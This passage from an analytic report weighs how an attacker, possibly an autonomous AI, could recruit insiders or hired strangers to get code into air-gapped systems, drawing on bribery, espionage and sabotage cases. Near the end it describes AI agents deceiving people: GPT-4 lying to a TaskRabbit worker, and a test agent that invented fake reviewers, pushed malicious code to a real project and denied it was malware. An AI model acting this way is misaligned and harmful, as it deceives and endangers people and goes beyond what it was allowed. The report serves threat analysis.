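Getting information back is harder still, since the drive has to return to an infected computer that is online. ESET studied a malware family called Ramsay, which gathered documents on infected machines and probably reached isolated ones when employees moved infected programs between computers. According to Schneier's *Ramsay Malware*, ESET could not work out how the operators retrieved the documents. An attacker who wants to destroy something doesn't need the drive to return, but may then never learn whether the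 attack worked.

About half of the malware families in ESET's review could send data out but could not receive commands or updates. If something unexpected happened inside the network, the attacker could not adjust the code. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands, which also had to arrive by USB drive. If a technician visits once a week and each visit allows one exchange, the attacker gets 52 exchanges a year. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could send new commands every five seconds, or 52 times in under five minutes.

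This matters less for spying on ordinary Windows computers, where code that copies every document it finds may be good enough, than for sabotaging a custom-built system, where the first version of the code is likely to contain mistakes. A knowing accomplice could help with some of those mistakes by choosing the day, reading an error message off the screen and coming back with a corrected version.

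## Employees paid to give criminals and spies access

Recruiters usually offer money to persuade an employee to take the risk of knowingly helping them. Nobody knows how often this works, because employees who accept keep quiet and those who refuse may just ignore the message. One refusal is known in unusual detail because the employee reported the offer to his company's security office and the FBI monitored the rest of the negotiation.

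### The offer to a Tesla employee

On 16 July 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov sent a WhatsApp message to a man he had met four years earlier, who worked for a company in Nevada, saying he was coming to the United States and would like to visit. The FBI affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020) does not name the company, but Fortune (2020) reported that Elon Musk confirmed it was Tesla and called the plot "a serious attack".

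Kriuchkov spent the first two days of August taking the employee and two companions on trips at his own expense. On the evening of the 3rd, in a bar, he told the employee that he worked for a group that paid people to put malware on their employers' networks. The group then copied the companies' data and demanded a ransom for not publishing it. It would pay the employee $500,000 and supply the malware on a thumb drive or as an email attachment, whichever he preferred.

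The group could have sent its malware by email, so Tesla's network was evidently connected to the internet. An insider would have made the attack easier, but the group could also have tried to get in remotely.

The employee reported the offer, and by 7 August FBI agents were watching and recording his next meeting with Kriuchkov. They monitored four more that month. The $1 million cited in most accounts of the case comes from these meetings. The employee said he would need more money and, when Kriuchkov asked how much, named that figure. Kriuchkov's group agreed eleven days later. The employee had already turned down $500,000, but he was now helping the FBI, so nobody knows whether a genuine offer of $1 million would have tempted him. According to the affidavit, he acted out of patriotism and a sense of obligation to his employer, and asked for nothing in return.

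Neither side trusted the other. The employee wanted $50,000 in advance, in case the group didn't pay after he helped. Kriuchkov asked what would stop the employee from keeping the money and doing nothing. An associate of Kriuchkov's said the group had never paid anyone in advance, and suggested an online escrow account, in which a third party holds the money until the job is done. The group eventually agreed to pay about $10,000 up front, then postponed the payment. After the FBI contacted Kriuchkov, he drove overnight to Los Angeles, where agents arrested him on 22 August, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020). He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to roughly the time he had already served, followed by deportation, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot*.

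The group hoped for a ransom of about $4 million. Its costs would have included $1 million for the employee, $250,000 for Kriuchkov and $250,000 for malware written for Tesla's network. Even for an ordinary company, the group wanted the employee to tell the developers about the network before they built the malware, just as the attackers at Natanz had wanted inside information first.

Kriuchkov claimed that employees of several other companies had done the same job, and that one of them was still at the same company three and a half years later. He admitted that another project had failed because of the employee. The affidavit doesn't confirm any of this, and Kriuchkov was trying to reassure a nervous recruit. If even part of it is true, some employees have taken such bribes without their employers finding out.

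### Coinbase and the BBC

In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, announced that hackers had stolen customer data by bribing contractors or employees outside the United States, and had then demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused to pay and estimated the breach would cost it $180 million to $400 million, Fortune (2025) reported. That December its chief executive announced the arrest of a former customer service agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

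Coinbase hired some of its support staff through TaskUs, an American outsourcing firm with a service centre in Indore, India. Molly White, who writes a technology newsletter, cites reports that Coinbase's overseas agents earned less than $5,000 a year. A class-action lawsuit described by Fortune (2025) alleges that one TaskUs employee began stealing customer records in September 2024. She photographed up to 200 records a day and sold them for $200 each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*. If these figures are right, selling 25 records would have brought in more than an agent's annual wages.

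The hackers also had many people they could try to bribe. In January 2025 TaskUs laid off 226 staff in Indore who had been working for Coinbase, according to Fortune (2025). Agents there could open customer records as part of their job, without installing anything. Very few people can reach the controls of an isolated plant, and a bribed employee would have to do something unusual. But if the site allows phones, an employee can get information out of an air-gapped system by photographing a screen. A bribe like this might therefore buy an attacker the technical details needed to write a payload, but would not get the payload into the system.

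The recruiter who approached the BBC's Joe Tidy worked entirely by text message. In *'You'll never need to work again'*, Tidy describes how someone calling themselves Syndicate contacted him on Signal in July 2025. Syndicate claimed to recruit for Medusa, a ransomware gang, and offered him 15 per cent of any ransom in return for access to his work computer. The offer soon rose to 25 per cent, with a guaranteed deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000.

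Tidy consulted a senior editor and played along for three days. When he stalled, Syndicate wrote "I'm not a patient person" and set a deadline. Then Tidy's phone filled with requests to approve a login to his BBC account, and the BBC cut off all his access as a precaution. Syndicate apologised, said the deal still stood, and disappeared a few days later.

Syndicate apparently assumed that Tidy had high-level access to BBC systems, which he did not, and may never have realised that he was the BBC's cyber correspondent. His refusal is weak evidence about how other employees would respond. Tidy notes that news had broken a few days before the first message that police in Brazil had arrested an IT worker for selling his login to hackers, and had linked the sale to the loss of $100 million.

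### The market for corrupt employees

Criminals also advertise for insiders on forums and on the messaging app Telegram, and several security firms count the advertisements. *Insiders for Hire*, a 2026 report by Intel 471, analysed 85 records. According to Help Net Security, 45 of them were attempts to recruit an insider, 15 contained claims of inside access or something similar, and 12 advertised services that depended on an insider. Some recruiters wanted people who would apply for a job at the target company and misuse their access once hired.

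Intel 471 found only 41 insider-related posts in 2025, 19 of them seeking an insider, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins*. The firm warned that much of the activity moves to private channels. Flashpoint's *Insider Threat Report* (2026) counted 927 distinct posts in October 2026 alone. The two firms evidently search different places and count different things, so neither total is a good guide to how common such recruitment is or how many employees would sell access.

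Many posts may also be false. TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 three quarters of the posts Flashpoint found came from insiders offering their own access. Anyone can pose as an insider to collect a payment, and Flashpoint could not verify the claims it collected.

Criminals who recruit insiders have developed ways to deal with the distrust that delayed Kriuchkov. TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders*, based on two years of observation, describes brokers, referral bonuses and escrow services. Most prices are modest. ITPro's *'The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore'* lists several from TrendAI's research, including $1,000 to $7,000 for lifting a ban on a social media account and $1,000 a day for a FedEx employee who could upload tracking information. Hackread's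 *Insiders Offered Cash by Cybercriminals to Bypass Company Security* reports that Check Point, another security firm, found offers of up to $15,000 for access at banks, telecoms companies and technology firms.

Most of these buyers want help committing fraud or getting into accounts. Transport, technology and telecommunications were the most common industries in Intel 471's sample, and FedEx and UPS were the companies named most often. None of the listings that Intel 471, TrendAI and Flashpoint describe in their public summaries involves an air-gapped system. Only 26 of Flashpoint's 927 posts concerned the public sector. Flashpoint has no separate category for energy or manufacturing, so a few relevant posts could be among the 428 it filed under "Other".

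TrendAI calls government insiders the "scarcest commodity" in the market and says that industry and energy seem to be the least targeted sector. Recruiters there mostly look for petrol-station and shop staff who can fit card skimmers to payment terminals. The criminals already have the skimmers and the technical knowledge, but need someone who can be alone with the terminal. An attacker trying to get into an air-gapped system also needs someone who can get to the machine, but at a much better guarded site.

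Criminals buy access to industrial companies, usually as a remote connection. In the listings analysed for TrendAI's *Mapping the Criminal Economy Targeting Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the most common ways in were remote-access gateways (21 per cent of records), remote desktop software (13 per cent) and stolen logins (12.5 per cent). One seller wanted $25 for access to a Thai manufacturer's production system. Brokers charge extra if the connection reaches the computers that control machinery.

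Criminals have little reason to bribe an engineer at those prices, and an isolated control system holds little they can resell. So the lack of listings may reflect what criminals want, and it is weak evidence of whether employees at isolated sites would take money. Intelligence services do want such people, but they don't need to advertise on Telegram.

### What moved convicted spies

The US defence department has for decades studied people caught selling secrets to foreign governments. Katherine Herbig wrote *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) for PERSEREC, the department's research centre on personnel security. She used mainly public sources to analyse 209 Americans who had spied or tried to. The table gives numbers of people, grouped by when they began. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States.

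| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 | 120 |
| Recruited | 33 | 27 | 27 | 87 |
| Main motive: money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Main motive: grievance | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Main motive: pleasing someone | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Main motive: coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Main motive: thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

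Most of these people volunteered. Of the 207 people for whom it is known how they started, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited another 30. Volunteers most often started by contacting a foreign embassy. Some were wrong about who the buyer was. Brian Orr, an engineer who had worked on the network that controls the US Air Force's satellites, sold two thumb drives of data for $5,000 to an undercover FBI agent who he thought represented China.

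Money was the main motive for about half of the 209. It was at least part of the motive for 37 of the 67 who began after 1990, or 55 per cent. Herbig's summary gives 28 per cent for this later group, but that is money's share of all the motives recorded, and many people had several.

Among the 50 recent spies whose earnings are known, 34 received nothing and none made as much as $1 million. Of the 66 whose sentences are known, 63 went to prison.

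Coercion is rare in these cases. It was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began before 1980, and it played a part for only two in each later period. Intelligence services can also find compromising material, so an AI that found some by breaking into an office network would not necessarily be more successful at coercion.

Payment has worked better when combined with deception. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who worked for a Chinese intelligence officer, befriended a Pentagon weapons analyst named Gregg Bergersen. Kuo paid for Bergersen's trips and gambling, suggested he might make him a partner in a consulting firm, and said the information was going to Taiwan. Bergersen gave him secret documents. Kuo also passed on payments of $800 to $1,500 to James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, for opinion papers on Asia. Fondren kept writing them after he returned to government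 work with a Top Secret clearance, and some contained classified information. He wrote 30 in all, so he earned at most about $45,000, less than a tenth of Kriuchkov's first offer. The FBI discovered Kuo only while investigating a different Chinese operation.

Herbig's figures cover people who decided to spy and whom the authorities identified. They leave out anyone who refused an offer of money, so they don't show how often people accept. Half of known spies could have acted mainly for money whether the acceptance rate was one in ten or one in ten thousand.

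Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly other cases that nobody has discovered or made public. Recruits may make up more of the real total than the table suggests, because someone a professional has carefully recruited is harder to catch than someone who walks into an embassy that the FBI is watching. The known cases are also about getting information out. Of the 209 people, 155 passed some on, and the authorities intercepted the other 54 before they could. Agreeing to carry code in, which may damage equipment and prompt an investigation at the site, is a different decision, and there is much less evidence about how people make it.

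The known criminal cases are a skewed sample too. The public knows about the Tesla offer because the employee reported it, about Medusa's because the target was a journalist, and about Coinbase because the hackers demanded a ransom. A buyer who wanted only access would have no reason to announce a success. A survey by Cifas, a British fraud prevention body, gives only a rough idea of how many people sell access. ITPro reports that it found one in eight British people have sold company logins or know someone who has, but the share who have sold a login could be far lower because one seller may have many acquaintances.

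### What an AI handler would change

No published experiment seems to have tested how well an AI can recruit insiders, so we have to infer its likely effect from where human recruiters struggled.

An AI would mainly reduce the time, money and risk involved in approaching each employee. Kriuchkov spent more than five weeks on one employee, crossed an ocean to meet him, was due a fee of $250,000 and was jailed. An AI could hold thousands of conversations at once for very little money, and the FBI couldn't arrest it. But more approaches would also mean more chances that somebody reports one.

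An AI could also choose its targets better, since a quick search would have shown that Tidy reported on cybercrime. It could correspond with an employee for months, whereas Syndicate lost patience within days and set off an alarm at the BBC. Kriuchkov admitted he didn't understand the technical side very well and had to phone associates, but an AI could answer an employee's technical questions itself.

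Tailoring the offer to the person might matter more than the size of the bribe, since about half of the spies Herbig studied acted mainly for reasons other than money. Even those who wanted money did not always want it only to spend. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began spying to pay his debts, later said the money had shown he was not a failure. An AI could offer one person cash, another a sense of importance and a third a cause, and could claim to represent whichever country the person favoured. Kuo did much the same with Bergersen, but as a friend, over restaurant meals and trips to Las Vegas. It is uncertain whether written messages alone could build that kind of trust.

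However well the recruiter writes, the employee would still fear getting caught, losing their job and probably going to prison. An AI could promise, as Kriuchkov did, that nobody would trace the malware back to the employee, but the employee would have no way to check. The AI could use the criminal market's escrow services to show that the money was real, though an autonomous AI would first have to get the money.

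Isolated sites also tend to vet their staff, which presumably removes some of the people most likely to accept a bribe. Employees who earn a good salary also have more to lose than a support agent on $5,000 a year. But vetting is far from a guarantee, since about 56 per cent of the spies in Herbig's most recent group held a current security clearance when they began spying.

Colleagues are also an imperfect safeguard. The Coinbase lawsuit alleges that the TaskUs employee recruited supervisors and team leaders into the scheme. Among the known ways investigators detected Herbig's recent spies, tips accounted for 22 per cent and surveillance for 36 per cent. Twelve of the 67 spied for five years or longer.

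An AI would also find it hard to tell whether a recruit had gone to the authorities. Kriuchkov sat in a car with the Tesla employee and didn't realise that the FBI was listening. An AI that communicated only by text could not be sure that the employee was the one typing. If it sent the payload to someone working with investigators, the investigators could analyse the code and warn other sites before the code crossed an air gap.

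## Strangers hired online for physical tasks, by states and by AI agents

Kriuchkov travelled overseas to make his offer to the Tesla employee in person. Russia and Iran now use messaging apps to recruit people for sabotage and spying abroad, and a recruit may never meet the person giving the orders or learn their name. An AI could direct recruits in the same way. Most of these recruits are hired outsiders with no authorised access to the place they target.

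### The Leyton warehouse fire

Late in the evening of 20 March 2024, two men set fire to two warehouse units in Leyton, east London, that handled aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. According to the judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), the order came from the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation that the Russian state had taken over the year before, and passed through three people in England before reaching the man who lit the fire.

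The first of the three was Dylan Earl, a drug dealer in Leicester who was 20 at the time of the fire. In June 2023 he joined a Wagner chat channel on Telegram, and he was soon in touch with accounts called Privet Bot and Lucky Strike. Their operators offered him money for "missions". Nothing in the judge's account suggests that Privet Bot was software, despite its name. At least eight advertisements on a pro-Wagner Telegram channel with over 500,000 subscribers invited people in Europe to contact Privet Bot.

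Earl offered the Leyton job to Jake Reeves, a contact in south London, who passed it to a friend from college, Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in two more men, one of whom found a driver through his mother. Only Earl knew that the fire was for Russia. Reeves later said that someone online had told him the target was a "bad person". Mensah received pictures of the site and made a plan that needed three men and a car. The group picked up petrol on the way, and Mensah filmed the fire and streamed it live to Earl.

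The attack caused about £1.3 million of damage and took sixty firefighters to deal with. It was also clumsy. A security camera recorded Mensah and his accomplice, who dropped a knife at the scene. Earl's Wagner contacts criticised the work and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Mensah said he had been promised £20,000, but there is no evidence that he received it. Reeves expected £8,000 but got a message that the job had not met Wagner's standards. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency.

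Within weeks Earl and Reeves were discussing plans to kidnap a Russian dissident and burn or bomb his restaurant and wine shop in Mayfair, although both buildings had flats above. Reeves now knew who was paying, and he asked Mensah to find someone who would set off an explosion for £20,000 to £30,000.

Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, and Reeves and Mensah the following week. Earl received 17 years in custody and six on licence, a sentence that also covered the Mayfair plot and drug offences. The three recruits who went to the warehouse each received between eight and ten years. The judge pointed out that no Russian faced any risk of arrest in Britain.

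### Russian recruitment across Europe

Russia began hiring strangers online partly because, after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Before then, Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of hostile incidents in Europe themselves, and since 2024 they have carried out fewer than one in ten, according to figures from the risk firm Dragonfly reported in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026).

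Recruiters ask few questions. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, based on a workshop the British defence think tank held in Warsaw in November 2025, describes participants who had posed as would-be recruits on Telegram. The recruiters asked for a copy of a passport or some basic personal details, didn't check them, and then sent a list of tasks to choose from.

*More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, is the most detailed public count, covering 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 people involved in them. About 95 per cent had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Many began with a simple task for very little money, then took on bigger tasks for higher fees, in some cases major arson or explosives attacks. About 90 per cent worked with at least one other person, so the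 lone disposable agent described in many news reports is unusual.

Money was the main motive. ICCT found a clear pro-Kremlin stance in only 26 of the 172, and most of those were still willing to take payment. It counts Earl's group among them, but the judge, who had seen the messages and medical reports, thought Earl's ideological remarks might have been role play and attributed his conduct to "simple and ugly greed". The judge's reading is better supported, and Mensah and the men in the car did not know there was a cause.

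A study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), summarised in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026), found 16 per cent more Russian sabotage incidents in Europe in the year to September 2026 than in the year before. Arson attacks rose from seven to 14, and incidents with explosive devices rose from four to 11. Unskilled people recruited online are by far the largest group involved, but a growing number of semi-skilled recruits can use home-made bombs.

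The failure rate of these operations is uncertain. DW reported on an earlier version of ICCT's count, in which recruits had carried out 89 of 110 incidents, or 81 per cent, and the authorities had foiled the other 21. The researchers think the number of foiled plots is much higher, because intelligence services often keep them secret. Attacks that do little damage also count as carried out. The arrest rate is uncertain too. ICCT notes that German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified anyone, though some of the attempts may have had nothing to do with Russia.

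Arrests do little to the people giving the orders. Fakti.bg's *Russian sabotage in Europe up 16% in a year* quotes the IISS view that arrests remove intermediaries but are unlikely to deter the Russian services behind them. An AI would lose even less when police caught one of its recruits, unless investigators could follow the money or messages back to the account it was using. RUSI describes a case of such tracing, in which analysts traced payments of about $1,000 to each of three saboteurs back to a single cryptocurrency wallet.

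### Israelis recruited by Iran

Iranian agents have sent Israelis thousands of Telegram messages offering money for trivial jobs, such as photographing a product in a supermarket, according to IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran*. Those who accept get harder assignments. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, reported that recruitment attempts rose by 400 per cent in 2025. It thwarted 120 espionage incidents that year, and prosecutors indicted 25 people.

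Totals differ because some are of people and others are of cases. In February 2026, ynet's *Small jobs, quick cash* reported 35 indictments covering about 60 defendants. By July, police were reporting indictments in more than 60 cases, according to Israel National News' *Israel recruits rabbis to counter Iran's spy recruitment campaign*. ynet reports that the Israeli authorities have so far stopped every plot to assassinate a senior figure.

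Fabian's *5 Israelis, among them a soldier, accused of spying for Iran* shows how recruitment can spread between friends. According to the indictment, an acquaintance offered a politics student at Tel Aviv University work investigating thieves and unfaithful spouses. The student brought in his girlfriend and then a conscript who repaired armoured vehicles, and the conscript brought in two more men. All took instructions over Telegram from an Iranian handler, knowing that the handler worked for a hostile state. Police arrested them in November 2026, after about two months of contact.

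The group refused some of the handler's requests. The student and his girlfriend wouldn't photograph a surveillance balloon after looking it up and realising it was at a military base. One of the later recruits turned down a job at an airport because it was "definitely Iranian espionage", then agreed to film the port at Eilat, where there is a naval base. The handler disliked that footage, so the conscript asked a woman he knew in Eilat to try again. She recognised the place as a military site and refused.

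The table compares payments in the Russian and Iranian campaigns. The Israeli figures and the murder offer from Iran are allegations that courts have not yet tested.

| Task | Payment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | A few dollars offered | RUSI |
| Installing a camera | $400 offered | RUSI |
| Filming a researcher's home in Netanya | $400 paid | Fabian |
| Revealing the location of an Iron Dome air-defence battery | About $1,000 paid | IBTimes UK |
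| Burning an IKEA shop in Vilnius | €10,000 promised, a used car received | RUSI |
| Burning the Leyton warehouse | £20,000 promised to Mensah, no evidence of payment | Central Criminal Court |
| Murder, for Russia | Up to $10,000 offered | RUSI |
| Murder of a reservist's own commander, for Iran | About $33,000 offered, not carried out | IBTimes UK |

These sums are small compared with the $500,000 that the Tesla employee turned down. Handlers also seem to cheat most on the larger fees, when the recruit has already committed a serious crime and can hardly complain. An AI with little money could cheat its recruits in the same way, at least until they stopped believing its promises.

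### RentAHuman and AI agents as employers

An early example of an AI getting a stranger's help comes from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, researchers at the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. GPT-4 wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it answered that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher was operating the website for the model, so the exchange is evidence that GPT-4 could invent a cover story, but not that it could run an errand from start to finish.

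RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people directly through a software connection. People list their skills and rates, agents post tasks called bounties, and workers receive cryptocurrency when a job is done, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The site claimed to have over 500,000 registered people, according to heise online's *Rent a human*.

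The site has far fewer jobs than workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 bounties publicly visible on 20 February, when the site was reporting 539,000 workers, or about 1,800 for every bounty. We Got This Covered's *Terrifying new website lets AI rent humans to run its errands* repeated a claim that the site had given out nearly 11,500 bounties. Totals like this probably count places for workers rather than bounties, since one bounty can offer hundreds of places. The 303 bounties had 12,049 places in total, exactly the number of bounties shown on the site's homepage that day.

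Few of those places were filled. Mehta and Deshkumar give a fill rate of 0.8 per cent, although another of their counts implies about 2.4 per cent. Posters had marked 37 bounties as completed, but 35 of these had no places filled. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a bounty and sent a screenshot as proof, but never received a reply or payment. Futurism found that within a week, people looking for work had overrun the board meant for AI agents' tasks.

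Little had changed by May. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 genuine task listings, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and found that posters had cancelled 404. Two rival sites had almost no listings between them. Of the 779 tasks, 48.5 per cent involved doing something in the physical world, and 37 per cent required a photo as proof. A handler who never meets the worker needs such proof, which is also why Mensah streamed the fire to Earl.

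Nobody knows how many of the posters are AI agents. In February, 99 of the 303 bounties came through the site's software connections, and one account posted 20 of them, typically 28 seconds apart. But a person can use those connections too, and an AI agent can post through the ordinary website. The site's own labels are little help. In February it labeled the posters of 300 of the 303 bounties "human", including all 99 that came through software. In May it marked 72 of the 779 listings, posted under only 20 names, as coming from agents or bots, which could again be an undercount.

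Some of the requests were harmful. Mehta and Deshkumar found people seeking bulk email accounts, help with one-time login codes, and someone to take job interviews in another person's place. Twelve bounties were for reconnaissance or real-world checks, including one to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them. Seven simple screening rules, which the researchers wrote after reading the bounties, flagged 52 of the 303 and were wrong about only one. A careful poster could easily reword a task to avoid them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that researchers need to repeat the study on other platforms and at other times to learn how common such abuse is.

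A typical bounty drew 29 applications, and the request for help with login codes drew 79. These counts suggest that an AI with money would have little trouble finding strangers to consider an odd job, although applying takes only a minute and doesn't commit anyone to doing the work.

One bounty from an agent called Clawdia asked for a person to deliver an item to someone in Barcelona at an exact time. Mehta and Deshkumar saw it as a complete route from software to the physical world with no apparent human review. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes what seems to be the same request, to hand a cold Pepsi to the agent's owner, David, at the door of a members' club. Neither paper reports whether anyone delivered the drink. A bounty like this is closer to a demonstration than to an AI pursuing its own plan.

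Krook's larger argument is that an AI agent could commit physical crimes by splitting them into errands, so that no worker knows the purpose. The Leyton case supports part of this, because Reeves recruited Mensah without knowing what was in the warehouse. But everyone who set out with petrol knew they were going to burn something. A worker who knows nothing about the crime will only do things that look innocent, and the instructions for a crime at a guarded site would soon look suspicious.

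### What hired strangers can reach

These campaigns show that a handler can reach people and win their cooperation without meeting them, which meets the second and third of the six conditions for getting a payload into an isolated system. They are much weaker evidence about whether recruits can get past site controls. The Leyton arsonists splashed petrol around the outside of the building. The Israeli student filmed a marina from a rooftop, and his friend's recruit filmed the naval base at Eilat from the coast. Other recruits have attacked railway lines, shops and monuments, which any member of the public can get close to.

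A person hired from a website would have the same difficulty at a nuclear plant or a military data centre, where the staff don't know them. Van Sabben got into Natanz because he had equipment to install there. Someone who arrived with a cover story but no appointment would probably not get past the gate.

Installing a payload on unfamiliar equipment inside the site would also take more skill than starting a fire with petrol, and the Wagner handlers were unhappy with how the Leyton recruits did even that. An AI could give instructions in advance, but it could not help the person while they were inside a site that bans phones.

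A proxy can still be useful without entering the site. People recruited by Russia have installed hidden cameras along military supply routes in Poland, according to RUSI, and an AI could use similar footage to learn which contractors visit a site and when. This would help with the first condition, finding a person with access, but would reveal little about the computers inside.

Proxies can also send things by post. In the summer of 2024, parcels sent from Lithuania exploded at DHL depots in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham. A delivery company will take a parcel into places its sender can't enter, and The Insider reports that some recruits don't know what is in the packages they carry. An incendiary device can do its damage in transit, but a USB drive or a replacement part has to pass any inspection at the site, and then an employee has to connect it to the isolated system. The attacker would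 again lose control by relying on an unwitting carrier.

### Proxies who recruit insiders or take jobs on site

A proxy with no access might know somebody who has it. This is the best reply to the argument that hired strangers are harmless to isolated systems, and the Israeli cases support it. The student had no access to any base, but he knew a soldier. According to the indictment, that soldier filmed two videos inside the base where he served and sent them to the Telegram group. Iran has also reached military staff who maintain equipment. Israel National News reports charges against two air force technicians who allegedly kept in contact with an Iranian agent for about a year.

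Military service is compulsory for most Israelis, so a recruiter who writes to young people at random will often reach a soldier or a soldier's friend. Far fewer people work at any one power station or on any one classified network, so an AI would have to choose its contacts more carefully, perhaps by finding an employee's friends on social media and recruiting one of them first. Unlike an anonymous account, a friend can vouch for an offer. Friends or relatives recruited 30 of the American spies in Herbig's study.

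Even an untargeted search sometimes finds a person with a useful job. Reeves worked at Gatwick airport, though nothing in the judge's account suggests that his handlers tried to use this. Shortly before the fire, one of Earl's online contacts claimed to be serving in the British military and offered to supply almost any intelligence Earl's paymasters asked for. The judge accepted that Earl was ready to corrupt this contact, but nobody seems to have established whether the contact was really a soldier.

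A handler who never meets a recruit is easy to fool. Prosecutors say that Meir Nahum, a computer science student, posed as an officer in an Israeli military intelligence unit and used AI tools to forge army documents. He and his brother allegedly earned about 100,000 shekels from an Iranian handler, and their lawyer argues that the information they supplied was false. Earl exaggerated to Wagner about his contacts, and the judge accepted that Reeves may have gone along with the Mayfair plot partly to get the money he was owed for the fire. An AI handler might be better at spotting inconsistencies, but recruits could also use AI to help them lie. If a recruit claimed to have put a payload in place behind an air gap, the AI might have no way to check, especially if the site banned cameras and the recruit couldn't film the delivery.

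Each additional person also makes discovery more likely. The Leyton fire involved six people, counting Earl and the driver. If each person independently had a one in ten chance of giving the plan away, six people would keep it secret 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶), compared with 81 per cent for two. People do not always report what they know. Ashton Evans, a drug dealer in Wales, learned about the Leyton attack in advance and later went to prison for keeping quiet. Police said relatives of the accused Israelis also knew about the contact with Iran. But these were friends and family of the recruits, whereas an employee at an isolated site may have been trained to recognise such an approach and has a security officer to report it to.

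An attacker who got a proxy hired at the site would not need to corrupt anyone already there. Intel 471 found criminals looking for people willing to take jobs as proxies at ordinary companies, and the RentAHuman bounty for a stand-in at job interviews paid $60 an hour. The stand-in would also have handled the other person's daily team communications, so the fraud seems to have been meant for a remote job. Work on an isolated system generally has to be done in person, and the employer will want to know who the applicant is.

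Many of the people Russia has recruited would be poor candidates for jobs with background checks. In ICCT's count, 26 per cent had a criminal record and about half did not live in the country they attacked. A patient recruiter could look for people more likely to pass. Four of the six men sentenced in the Leyton case had no previous convictions, and Reeves kept his airport job while using ketamine heavily. Cleaning and maintenance firms may also check their staff less thoroughly than the site's operator does.

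Such a plan would take far longer than an arson attack. The proxy would have to apply, pass the checks, start work and wait until they could reach the right machine alone, which might take months or years. Earl and his recruits organised a fire in days, and police arrested him three weeks later. An AI would have to keep paying the proxy until the opportunity came, or keep them loyal some other way. By then the proxy would be an insider with a salary to lose, and would know that the person behind the messages had planned a crime from the start.

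## AI agents that deceived or threatened people during tests

Wagner and Iran's intelligence services wanted to recruit people, and an AI working for them could do it on their orders. An autonomous AI would have to come up with the idea of recruiting people itself. Most of the evidence that one might do so comes from simulations. But in July 2026, an agent in a British government test tried to trick real people into helping it, without being told to deceive anyone.

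### The British test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was comparing two simulated company networks on which agents practise hacking. Each agent had to work alone over many steps to find a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

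Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected partners, took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models never did so in their 44 runs. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions as part of one long effort, so there were fewer than 19 separate attempts.

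That agent had searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for words related to its task. It found an open-source project that it mistook for part of the exercise, and tried to get malicious code into it. Such projects take contributions from strangers, but a maintainer has to approve each one. The agent looked up the project's two maintainers, presented the code as an ordinary bug fix, and invented people to support it. One of them vouched for the code as an independent reviewer, and others wrote to the maintainers.

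A GitHub user warned publicly that the code was malware, and the agent denied it. Willison (2026) reproduces part of AISI's technical report, in which the agent plans when its invented reviewer should comment next so that the comment will look independent. The agent then replaced the code with a new malicious version and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also considered starting again under another name. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

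One suspicious member of the public did run the code to see what it would do, which briefly gave the agent access to the environment they ran it in. They had chosen a secure, isolated environment, so the agent gained nothing useful. AISI says that in several cases human vigilance, rather than any reliable technical barrier, prevented a worse outcome.

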